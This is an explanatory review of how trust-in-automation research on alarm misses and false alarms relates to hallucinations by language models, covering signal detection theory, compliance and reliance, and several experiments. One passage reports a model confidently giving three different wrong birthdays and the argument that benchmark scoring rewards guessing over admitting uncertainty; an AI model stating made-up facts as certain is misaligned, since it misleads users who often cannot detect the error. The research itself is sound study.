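# Hallucinations compared with misses and false alarms in research on trust in automation

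## Background: two kinds of alarm error, and what a hallucination is

Research on trust in automation studies how people use machines that do part of a job for them, such as autopilots, fire detectors and software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays, and how that use changes after the machine makes mistakes. Much of the experimental work concerns alarms, which can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a failure to signal an event that has occurred, and a *false alarm* is a signal for an event that has not. Experiments over the past quarter century have found that misses and false alarms damage trust and use in different ways.

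Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make a mistake that looks rather different from a miss or a false alarm. They produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, and readers often notice nothing wrong. Such a statement is usually called a *hallucination*. Most of the alarm experiments predate the wide use of language models, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to hallucinations.

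### Signal detection theory in one kitchen

Signal detection theory is a way of scoring anything that has to tell events from non-events. Take a smoke alarm in a kitchen over 1,000 evenings. A fire starts on 10 of them, and on the other 990 somebody is only cooking. When there is a fire, the alarm either sounds (a *hit*) or stays silent (a miss). When somebody is only cooking, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a *correct rejection*). If the alarm sounds for 9 of the 10 fires and on 99 of the 990 harmless evenings, its hit rate is .90 and its false-alarm rate is .10.

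Two properties of the alarm produce these numbers. The sensor measures smoke, and a fire usually gives a higher reading than toast, but the readings overlap: a slow fire may give off less smoke than a badly burnt steak. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the typical reading for a fire and the typical reading for cooking, relative to how much the readings scatter. The *threshold* is the reading at which the alarm sounds. Improving the sensitivity takes a better sensor, whereas anyone with a screwdriver can move the threshold. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

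d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(.50) is 0, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.10) is −1.28. The kitchen alarm has a d′ of 2.56. An alarm with a d′ of 0 would be as likely to sound for toast as for fire.

The owner, tired of the false alarms, raises the threshold. The sensor is the same, so d′ stays at 2.56. If the hit rate falls to .70, then by the formula the false-alarm rate is about .02.

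| Over 1,000 evenings | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 7 |
| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 20 |
| Correct rejections | 891 | about 970 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | about a quarter |
| Share of silences that are true | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The owner has eliminated four in five false alarms, but the alarm now misses two more fires. With this sensor, no setting reduces both errors at once. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton built four alarms with the same sensitivity (d′ = 2.32) but different thresholds. The one with the highest threshold caught 67% of events and gave a false alarm on 3% of non-events. The others caught 75%, 85% and 91% of events and gave false alarms on 5%, 10% and 15% of non-events, respectively.

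Designers of safety equipment usually choose a low alarm threshold because they consider a miss the more serious error. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), tested a neutral and a low threshold on a cockpit display that warned student pilots of aircraft likely to pass too close. At the neutral threshold, the display detected 36 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms for 34 harmless aircraft. At the low threshold, it detected 42 of the 46 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms.

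### What an alarm is worth, and what a silence is worth

Somebody standing in the kitchen never sees a hit rate. That person hears an alarm, or hears nothing, and has to decide what it is worth. Two figures answer this. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silences that are true:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

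NPV = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses)

With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of occasions on which the event really occurs (the base rate), the same values are:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs. At its low threshold, the kitchen alarm sounds for 90% of fires and stays silent on 90% of harmless evenings, but only 8% of its alarms are true because harmless evenings outnumber fires 99 to 1. If fires broke out every other evening, 90% of its alarms would be true. Real hazards are mostly rare. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts, well over half of the alarms may be false. Laboratory experiments tend to make the event happen on about half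 of the trials to collect enough data, so an alarm in the laboratory can be much more likely to be true than one in the field with the same sensor and threshold.

Moving the threshold raises one value and lowers the other. On the cockpit display, lowering the threshold from neutral to low reduced the share of alarms that were true from 78% to 72% and raised the share of silences that were true from 71% to 82%.

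Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, named the two matching responses. He had already suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). *Compliance* is acting as if there is an event when the system signals one, such as leaving the house when the smoke alarm sounds. *Reliance* is acting as if all is well when the system is silent, such as staying in bed because the alarm has not sounded. A person can show a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a cook who has heard 99 false alarms may ignore the next one but still sleep soundly when the detector is silent.

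Meyer's analysis is also normative, in that it sets out what a rational user would do. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), state that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value. Once an alarm is sounding, the number of fires it missed while silent has no bearing on whether the current alarm is true. Likewise, when the alarm is silent, the number of false alarms it has given has no bearing on whether there is a fire.

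The rule assumes both values are known, but a real owner has to guess them from experience, so a reasonable person might sometimes break it. A run of false alarms might come from a low threshold, in which case the owner should trust silence more than usual, or from a bad sensor, in which case the owner should trust silence less. In experiments, people do seem to break the rule, mostly in one direction. False alarms have tended to lower reliance as well as compliance.

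Experimenters can measure compliance by how quickly people react to an alarm, and reliance by how well they manage a second task while the alarm is quiet, since people who rely on the silence should have attention to spare. Wiczorek and colleagues applied signal detection theory to the users, who, like the alarm, have a threshold for declaring that a target is present, for example in a blurred image. They measured compliance as how far that threshold drops after an alert, and reliance as how far it rises after an all-clear, both compared with unaided work. Their system gave the all-clear as a green cue, where most alarms would simply be silent.

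Researchers in this field do not use labels consistently. Zuniga and colleagues, for instance, use "reliance" for agreeing with a system that reports a tumour and "compliance" for agreeing with one that reports none, which is the reverse of Meyer's usage.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

Compliance and reliance are things people do, while trust is something they report feeling. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or a machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. In their review, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the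 operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect whether the operator uses it.

A *trust rating* is a person's report of how much they trust a system, usually given on a questionnaire. People may use a system more or less than their rating suggests. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites operators who reported high trust but chose to run the process manually, and others who reported low trust but kept using poor automation, particularly when they were busy.

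Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, measured the gap by collecting published correlations between trust ratings and actual use. The weighted average was .15, so differences in trust ratings accounted for only about 2% of the differences in use. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, but those two extremes came from samples of eighteen and six people, so the spread is partly noise. Trust ratings were better at predicting how much people monitored the machine. Three correlations from eye-movement studies averaged −.31, meaning that people who trusted the machine more tended to look at it less. The journal version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), again reports a low average correlation.

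Ratings still have some value. The correlations compare one person with another, and a person who rates every machine highly may use none of them much. But in the studies Patton reviewed that varied the machine's accuracy, ratings and use tended to rise and fall together. For alarms, Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017), work with the hypothesis that people hold two kinds of trust, one in a system's signals and one in its silences. If so, a single question about trust in "the system" combines the two, and a rating could stay the same while one kind rose and the other fell.

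### "Reliance" in papers on language models

In research on language models, *reliance* usually means something different from what Meyer meant. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) is about people who act on a model's response as if it were correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect predictions and underreliance as rejecting correct ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts inappropriate delegation, such as handing a whole decision to the model, as overreliance.

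Adopting or acting on a language model's answer is more clearly called *acceptance*, because it has nothing to do with silence. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increase "reliance" on both correct and incorrect responses, where "reliance" means accepting the answers. A reader who comes from the alarm literature could misread this as people becoming less vigilant while a system is silent.

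Acceptance also has weaknesses as a measure. According to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), most studies measure only whether users end up agreeing with the output, which doesn't distinguish users who considered the answer and agreed from those who copied it without reading it. Acceptance also doesn't show whether the system deserved it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats an older warning against using observed dependence as a measure of trustworthiness, and adds that records of real conversations show what users type next but not most of their beliefs or later decisions.

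### Hallucinations, omissions and errors that nobody notices

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods and treat them as a special case of language model errors. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Each answer looked like a correct one, so only someone who knew the date or asked more than once could have noticed the error. They argue that models hallucinate partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

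The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. It later came to cover content that is false about the world. These meanings can conflict. Suppose a model receives a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. The reply is true but contradicts the source.

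Liu and colleagues define hallucination relative to an explicit reference, which may be a document, a database or the real world, with a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They split the output into single claims and mark each as true, false or unknown against that reference. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false, and unknown claims do not count. In one of their examples, a model names a capital for Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film, and gives its population as two million. The capital is a hallucination because, according to the document given to the model, Freedonia has none. The population claim is marked unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination.

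A wider definition is more useful for a comparison with alarms, because a reader who repeats the population figure is also repeating something nobody could back up. In this wider sense, a *hallucination* is false or unsupported content that a language model presents as fact, which excludes hedged statements. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) likewise restricts the term to statements without qualifying language, so a reply that symptoms "could be" a sign of either of two illnesses does not count.

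An *omission* is information that an answer needed to include but left out. Another example from Liu and colleagues shows a hallucination and an omission in the same summary. A news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and that its shares fell 8%. The model hallucinates that the company exceeded expectations and leaves out the fall in the share price, which is an omission if the reader is an investor. The omission adds no false sentence that the reader could catch.

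An error is *detected* if the user recognises it, at the time or later, and *undetected* if the user takes it for a correct output. Detection therefore depends on the user as well as on the text. An investor who has read the article will spot the false summary at once, while one who has not may well trade on it. Hallucinations tend to go undetected because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, models can state them in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

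In many of the alarm experiments, users usually learned of an error soon after it happened. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students watch a gauge with an automatic alert. After every 30-second trial, the screen flashed green if the student's response was right and red if it was wrong. The experimenters had told the students beforehand whether an imperfect aid would err towards misses or towards false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues also gave a verdict after each trial. Information from outside the system about whether its output was correct is called *outcome feedback*. Ordinary alarms often come with a rough version of it, since a cook who hears the alarm can look round and see that toast set it off.

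In a study by Zuniga and colleagues, nobody told participants when the alarm had missed something. The 60 students steered a drill in a simulated mine while a cart filled up in a hidden window, and a tone told them, with the error rates given above, when the cart was full. If the misses had troubled the students, those whose alarm caught only 67% of full carts should have opened the window unprompted more often than those whose alarm caught 91%, but there was no significant difference. This is weak evidence, since the students did not react to false alarms either (they answered about 97% of all tones, whatever the alarm's error rate). Zuniga and colleagues suspect that looking took too little effort for anyone to bother adjusting. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that people can only lower their opinion of a machine for failures they know about.

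The findings on misses and false alarms come largely from people who learned of the errors soon after they happened. People often don't notice that a language model's answer is false, or notice only after acting on it, so it is an open question whether those findings hold for hallucinations.

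## The gauge-monitoring experiment: false alarms did more harm than misses

By Meyer's rule, false alarms should reduce only compliance, making people slower to act on an alert, and misses should reduce only reliance, making people less willing to leave a silent system alone. Dixon and colleagues tested this in their gauge experiment, which appeared as a technical report in March 2006 and in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007. They found that misses lowered only reliance, while false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance.

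### The drone simulations that came first

The question came out of an earlier study by Dixon and Wickens, *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Pilots flew a simulated drone between waypoints and searched for targets along the way. They also watched for system failures on four easy-to-read gauges, each with a green zone and a red zone, helped by an auditory alert that was sometimes wrong. In Dixon and colleagues' summary, a higher miss rate changed only the measures of reliance, while a higher false-alarm rate seemed to change the measures of both reliance and compliance. The second finding was uncertain because the scores on the pilots' other tasks were too coarse to support firm statistical conclusions.

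In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study with an eye tracker and 39 student pilots. One group had no alert, one had a perfect alert and two had faulty ones. Over ten system failures, the false-alarm-prone alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone alert gave one false alarm and missed three failures. When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the false-alarm-prone alert took 16 seconds on average to look at the gauges after it sounded. Pilots with the other two alerts took 4 to 4.5 seconds. Wickens and colleagues estimated that pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert then spent another 7.5 seconds studying the gauges to make sure the alert was true.

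That is a large loss of compliance, but the evidence on reliance was more ambiguous. In quiet stretches, pilots with the perfect alert spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, against 11.3% for the false-alarm group, 13% for pilots with no alert and 18.6% for the miss group. False alarms therefore seemed to remove most of the saving in attention that an alert should bring, and Wickens and colleagues suggested that they had caused a "general distrust". But the false-alarm-prone alert had also missed one failure in ten, so a sensible pilot would have kept checking the gauges to some extent anyway.

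Dixon and colleagues tried to remove these doubts. Each of their faulty aids made only misses or only false alarms. Each student encountered more than 35 errors, including those in practice, whereas the pilots had encountered two or three of the main kind. The second task also gave a continuous score, so that small shifts of attention would show up.

### Two aids with the same accuracy

Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois did two tasks on one screen and were paid $9 an hour plus performance bonuses. In the upper half, they used a joystick to keep a ball on target. If they let go, the ball drifted to the edge of its box. The lower half showed a gauge that the experimenters had deliberately made hard to read. A bar around the rim showed thousands and a needle inside it showed hundreds, so the student had to combine the two. A target value and a tolerance appeared next to the gauge.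 If these were 5,500 and 800, for example, the student had to work out that the safe range was 4,700 to 6,300 and then judge whether a reading of about 5,975 fell inside it. The target and tolerance changed on every trial. If the reading left the safe range, the student had to press a key as quickly as possible. The instructions gave the two tasks equal priority.

Each student did 20 practice trials and 80 scored ones, all 30 seconds long. Half of the trials had a failure, which began 5 to 12 seconds in and kept the needle out of range until the student responded or the trial ended. Students could press the key only once per trial and could not undo the response.

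The experimenters divided the students into four groups of eight. One group had no aid. In the other three, a synthetic voice said "one" whenever the aid registered a failure. The predictive values below follow from the trial counts.

| Over 80 scored trials | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
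| Correct rejections | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 40/40 = 1.00 | 40/72 = .56 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Negative predictive value | 40/40 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 40/72 = .56 |
| Trials on which the aid was right | 80 (100%) | 48 (60%) | 48 (60%) |

The two faulty aids made opposite kinds of error but were equally accurate, each being right on 48 of 80 trials. Each had one perfect predictive value and one of .56. They also had the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 1.4. Because d′ cannot be calculated when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, this figure counts half an error in place of none, a common correction that Dixon and colleagues also used when scoring the students. One aid being worse than the other therefore cannot explain any difference in behavior between the two groups.

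An ideal user of the false-alarm-prone aid would ignore the gauge until the voice spoke, because the aid never missed a failure. The user would then check the gauge before pressing the key, because an alert was only slightly more likely than not to be true. An ideal user of the miss-prone aid would press the key as soon as the voice spoke, and otherwise watch the gauge as if there were no aid.

### How the four groups performed

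Dixon and colleagues used tracking error, meaning how far the ball strayed, to measure reliance. They counted it only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or false alarm. The students had nothing to react to yet, so a student who let the ball drift was presumably looking at the gauge.

| Group average | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
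| Tracking error before any alert or failure (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all trials (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time after a true alert (seconds) | 0.91 (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Dixon and colleagues almost certainly swapped the labels on the first two tracking figures in their technical report, and the table corrects this. The report gives 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid. Since a higher figure means worse tracking, the perfect aid would have made the students worse, yet the same sentence says it may have improved their performance. The significance test also suggests a swap. The report gives p = .07 for a t of 1.53 with 14 degrees of freedom, which is the result of a one-sided test when the difference lies in the predicted direction. If the perfect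 aid had made tracking worse, the same test would have given about .93. The main finding is the same with either labeling, because both figures are far below 243.

On the gauge task, the false-alarm group was less sensitive and slower than the miss group, and both differences were statistically significant. The miss group's d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 94% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer, and the false-alarm group's 2.04 corresponds to about 85%. The false-alarm group also did significantly worse than the students who had no aid, so they would have done better to ignore the voice, which they were free to do. The miss group was about as accurate and as fast as the unaided students.

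The tracking results are weaker evidence that false alarms are worse than misses. Together, the two faulty-aid groups tracked significantly worse than the unaided group, but the difference between them (243 versus 182) was not significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that false alarms damaged the second task more than misses did. In their discussion, Dixon and colleagues make the more careful claim that false alarms did at least as much damage.

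The groups were also very small. Dixon and colleagues dropped one student from the miss group for extremely poor tracking, which left seven. Such exclusions are common, but including that student would have raised the miss group's average error and narrowed, or perhaps closed, the gap between the two faulty aids.

### When students agreed with the aid

Dixon and colleagues also calculated how often the students agreed with the aid. Students agreed if they pressed the key in response to an alert or didn't press it when the aid was silent.

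| Share of trials on which students agreed | True alerts | False alarms | Correct silences | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 96% of 40 | none occurred | 93% of 40 | none occurred |
| False-alarm-prone aid | 93% of 40 | 35% of 32 | 92% of 8 | none occurred |
| Miss-prone aid | 100% of 8 | none occurred | 82% of 40 | 5% of 32 |

The students went along with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses. For the average student, that is about 11 of 32 false alarms and one or two of 32 misses. Students in the miss group evidently watched the gauge closely, since they caught about 95% of the failures their aid missed. They may even have been too alert, since they reported a failure on 18% of the trials where nothing was wrong and the aid correctly gave no alarm.

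The false-alarm group agreed with 93% of true alerts, but these students took 1.69 seconds to press the key after a true alert, four times as long as the perfect-aid group. Dixon and colleagues infer that they agreed only after checking the gauge for themselves, so the agreement rate alone would overstate their compliance. Their 35% agreement with false alerts is harder to explain. If they checked every alert, they apparently still misread the gauge or gave in to the voice in those cases.

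Some students disagreed even with the perfect aid, although the experimenters had told them it was perfectly reliable. They failed to respond to 4% of its alerts and reported failures on 7% of the trials where it was correctly silent. A small part of the disagreement in the other groups may therefore come from ordinary slips of attention and have little to do with trust.

### Compliance and reliance are not independent

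The results for misses matched Meyer's rule. Students in the miss group responded to an alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds), even though their aid had missed four out of five failures. With seven students and eight alerts each, the experiment might not have detected a small effect, but the averages don't suggest one.

False alarms were an exception to the rule. They slowed responses to alerts, as expected, but the false-alarm group also tracked badly before any alert had sounded, when they could safely have ignored the gauge. To rule out other causes, Dixon and colleagues repeated the analysis on trials with no failures or alerts. The false-alarm group still tracked significantly worse than the perfect-aid group. They concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent.

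The students may have had good reason to keep watching the gauge at first. The experimenters had warned them that the aid tended towards false alarms, but that didn't rule out an occasional miss. Such caution became harder to justify over the 80 trials, as the aid caught all 40 failures. The analysis averages over the whole session, so it doesn't show whether the students' tracking improved as they learned this.

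It is also unclear whether people have two kinds of trust or only one. A single level of trust in the aid could explain the results if misses lowered it a little and false alarms lowered it a lot. A slight loss of trust might be enough to make students watch the gauge when the aid was silent, while only a severe loss would make them hesitate after an alert. Misses would then reduce only reliance, and false alarms would reduce both reliance and compliance, as Dixon and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out a single process of this kind.

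The agreement rates fit the idea of a single level of trust less well. The false-alarm group agreed with fewer true alerts than the miss group (93% against 100%) but with more correct silences (92% against 82%), and both differences were significant. If one level of trust governed both behaviours, the group with less trust should have agreed less often in both cases. But the 92% comes from only eight silent trials per student. A student who checked the gauge, found nothing wrong and did nothing was also counted as agreeing with the silence, despite having checked the gauge instead of relying on the silence.

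Other experiments have not always found this imbalance. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their cockpit display, pilots' compliance fell but their performance on their other task improved. A baggage-screening experiment, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018), found no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on accuracy or response times.

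### Three explanations for the extra damage

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms also lowered reliance, and note that more than one could be true.

One possible explanation is the number of interruptions. Over the scored trials, the false-alarm group heard the voice 72 times, the perfect-aid group 40 times and the miss group 8 times. A sudden sound pulls attention away from the task, so the group that heard the most sounds might track worst, regardless of what they thought of the aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest testing this by giving every group the same number of attention-grabbing events. However, they measured tracking before the voice spoke on each trial, so the sound itself cannot have disrupted tracking at that moment. Expecting a sound might have, since the false-alarm group heard one on nine trials out of ten.

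Another explanation is *salience*, or how readily an error draws the user's attention. When a false alarm sounds, the user hears it, looks at the gauge and sees at once that nothing is wrong. A miss makes no sound, so the user may not notice it until the end of the trial, if at all. Dixon and colleagues suggest that because false alarms are so noticeable and often annoying, users may conclude that the aid is error-prone and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silences. They warn designers that people may notice information because it is conspicuous, even when less conspicuous information matters more.

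The experiment only partly supports the salience explanation, that more noticeable errors do more damage to trust. If that were right, hallucinations should do very little damage, because a fluent falsehood is among the hardest errors to notice. Judging by their responses, students caught about 95% of the misses while the trial was still running but rejected only about 65% of the false alarms, so false alarms fooled them more often. If salience made false alarms more harmful, it must have worked through something other than detection, perhaps the annoyance of an interruption or the vividness of a voice that turns out to be wrong. Later experiments tested the idea more directly, and Wiczorek and colleagues found that false alarms lowered reliance even when both kinds of error were equally visible.

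The remaining explanation is that the students were preparing. To check an alert, they had to read two numbers, work out the safe range and compare it with an awkward gauge. A student who expected an alert on almost every trial, and expected nearly half of them to be false, might sensibly do some of this in advance. Tracking would then suffer before the alert because the student was preparing for it, not because the student distrusted the system when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because preparation should have made the students quicker to decide, and they were slower than any other group, even the unaided students, who had to read the same gauge. This is fair evidence against preparation, but it isn't conclusive. The unaided students had probably been following the needle continuously and may have seen it leave the safe range, while students who had glanced at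 the gauge earlier would still have had to look back and check.

If preparation was even part of the cause, the tracking scores overstate the loss of reliance. A student can believe the aid never misses a failure and still look at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert.

### Almost every error came to light

The screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had responded correctly, and students could easily infer from this whether the aid had been right. A red flash meant a false alarm if the student had pressed the key after a voice alert, and a miss if the voice had been silent and the student had done nothing. A green flash was just as informative, since a student who had overruled the aid then knew that the aid had been wrong. The main exception was when a student pressed the key before a failure began. This counted as the student's error, so students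 could learn little about the aid from the red flash.

Students also learned of errors quickly. The *discovery delay* is the time between a user's accepting a false output and learning that it was false. Failures and false alarms began at least 5 seconds into a 30-second trial, so the delay was never more than about 25 seconds. The average student accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms, but learned of each mistake within that time.

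The advance warning also mattered. Telling students that an aid tends to miss failures is close to telling them to watch the gauge, and the miss group did watch it. Of the 32 failures their aid missed, they overlooked one or two. The misses mainly hurt their tracking, because they had to keep looking away from the ball. Without a warning or a flash, students might have kept relying on the aid's silence. Their tracking could then have stayed good while failures went unnoticed, and a measure of reliance would have shown no harm from the misses.

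A chatbot user who accepts a false answer gets no alert, such as a flashing red screen, so they may not discover the error for weeks, if ever. Later experiments with a faulty assistant compared how trust changed with and without such feedback.

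## Later experiments on why false alarms cost more

In the gauge experiment, students heard a voice when there was a false alarm and nothing when there was a miss, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of how it was presented. Other experiments, a few of them earlier, have presented both errors in the same form, changed how serious they seemed, or placed them on easy or difficult trials. False alarms still did more damage than misses under some of these changes, but not under others.

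### Making the two errors equally visible

Rice and McCarley (2011) had young adults screen simulated X-ray images of baggage with an automated aid. The aid's result appeared in a text message at the start of every trial, so an all-clear was as easy to see as an alert. Another message at the end showed participants whether they had answered correctly. Even so, participants whose aid was prone to false alarms performed worse and used the aid less than those whose equally reliable aid was prone to misses.

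In a second experiment, Rice and McCarley presented the aid's false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments, and the gap between the effects of false alarms and misses shrank. They concluded that false alarms have more *cognitive* salience than misses, meaning that they weigh more in a person's mind even when they are no more conspicuous on the screen. The term does more to describe the result than to explain it, but the experiment does show that some of the harm depends on how people interpret an unnecessary alert, which a designer can influence without changing the detector.

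Wiczorek and colleagues tested systems that each made both kinds of error, whereas each faulty aid in the gauge experiment made only one. Sixty students, fifteen to a group, looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits after seeing a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat"). In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. The students with the better red cues relied on the green cues, while those with the worse red cues did not measurably do so. Under Meyer's rule, both groups should have relied on the green cues equally.

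The other two groups had the reverse arrangement, with red cues right 90% of the time and green cues right either 95% or 75% of the time. The less accurate green cues had no significant effect on compliance with red cues. This result is also evidence that the drop in reliance in the first comparison was not just a general loss of trust in a less sensitive system. In both comparisons, sensitivity fell by the same amount (from a d′ of 3.03 to 1.93) when the predictive value fell from .95 to .75, but only reliance declined. With fifteen students in each group, the experiment could still have missed a moderate loss of compliance.

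*No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* tried to repeat the baggage result, with less success. It tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their bias. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets freely and others to report them sparingly, and was neutral for the rest. Under every points system, people with the miss-prone aid responded faster when a target was present. Across all trials, though, false alarms did no more general harm than misses. The effect therefore seems fragile even in the baggage task, which was the first to show it when misses and false alarms were equally visible.

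### Errors on tasks that look easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked whether the difficulty of the failed task matters more than the kind of failure. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first study, the aid made only misses, on easy targets for one group and difficult targets for another. In the second study, the aid made errors on difficult trials for everyone, but some participants also saw it make misses on easy trials, and others saw it make false alarms on easy trials.

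In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail at something easy trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects.

People who reason this way assume that the same targets are hard for machines and people. If a machine misses a target that anyone could see, they conclude that it must be bad at detecting faint ones. They can be wrong, because a detector may miss an obvious target, for example one seen from an unusual angle, and still outperform people on the rest.

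In everyday life, false alarms may also damage trust more than misses partly because they more often involve easy judgments that the user would never have got wrong. When a smoke alarm sounds and the cook finds only toast, the mistake is obvious. A fire that the alarm misses may have been a slow one that the cook would have missed too. This cannot fully explain the result of the gauge experiment, where the false alarms were hard to spot.

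How people explain an error to themselves also affects their trust in automation. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students initially expected the automated aid to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and use, even when the trust was unwarranted.

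*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reviews driving studies that separate false alarms, such as a warning on an empty road, from *unnecessary* alarms, for which the driver can see a plausible reason, such as a pedestrian who stops at the kerb. In both cases the system makes the same error, signalling an event that does not occur. Drivers nevertheless comply more with systems that give unnecessary alarms, and rate them more favourably, than systems that give false ones.

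### The fear of overlooking something

False alarms may reduce reliance only because reliance is easily lost when people are afraid of misses. Obeying a false alarm usually wastes a little effort, but believing a false all-clear can mean overlooking a bomb or a tumour. A cautious person might therefore stop relying on all-clears at the first sign that the system is flawed, such as a false alarm.

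Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts* (2016), tested this by changing the apparent stakes. Seventy-two students searched blurred grids for the digit 3, with each grid shown for one second. They earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and they could give up 2 points to see the grid for another three seconds. Half were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red and green cues. The others were told that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which showed dark blue and light blue cues.

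Each student worked with one of three systems.

| Share of cues that were right | Neutral | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Target" cues (positive predictive value) | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| "No target" cues (negative predictive value) | 80% | 80% | 60% |

In the cancer version, students with the false-alarm-prone system often paid to re-check both kinds of cue, even though its all-clears were as accurate as the neutral system's. Students with the miss-prone system mainly re-checked the all-clears. The gauge experiment found the same imbalance using a different measure. In the tissue version, students with the false-alarm-prone system re-checked much less, and the imbalance disappeared.

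Students with the neutral system also re-checked all-clears more often than alerts, although both were right 80% of the time. That fits the idea that people demand more accuracy from an all-clear than from an alert. But students did the same in the tissue version, where neither answer should have seemed more dangerous than the other. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that searching for a particular digit still felt to students like looking for something they must not miss.

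The support for the account is suggestive at best. Each combination of story and system had only twelve students. If the account is right, the imbalance should have depended on the story, but the test for that three-way interaction was not significant. The two versions differed in their colours and labels as well as in the stakes.

In a review of the field, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes more evidence that reliance is fragile, from a simulated chemical plant. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%, operators' unchecked compliance fell by roughly a quarter. Unchecked reliance fell by about as much when the share of true silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. In relative terms, however, the two error rates rose by similar amounts. The share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences increased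 by a factor of 3.5, from 2% to 7%. If people react to these relative increases, their responses to the two errors were not so different, and the results need not show a strong aversion to misses.

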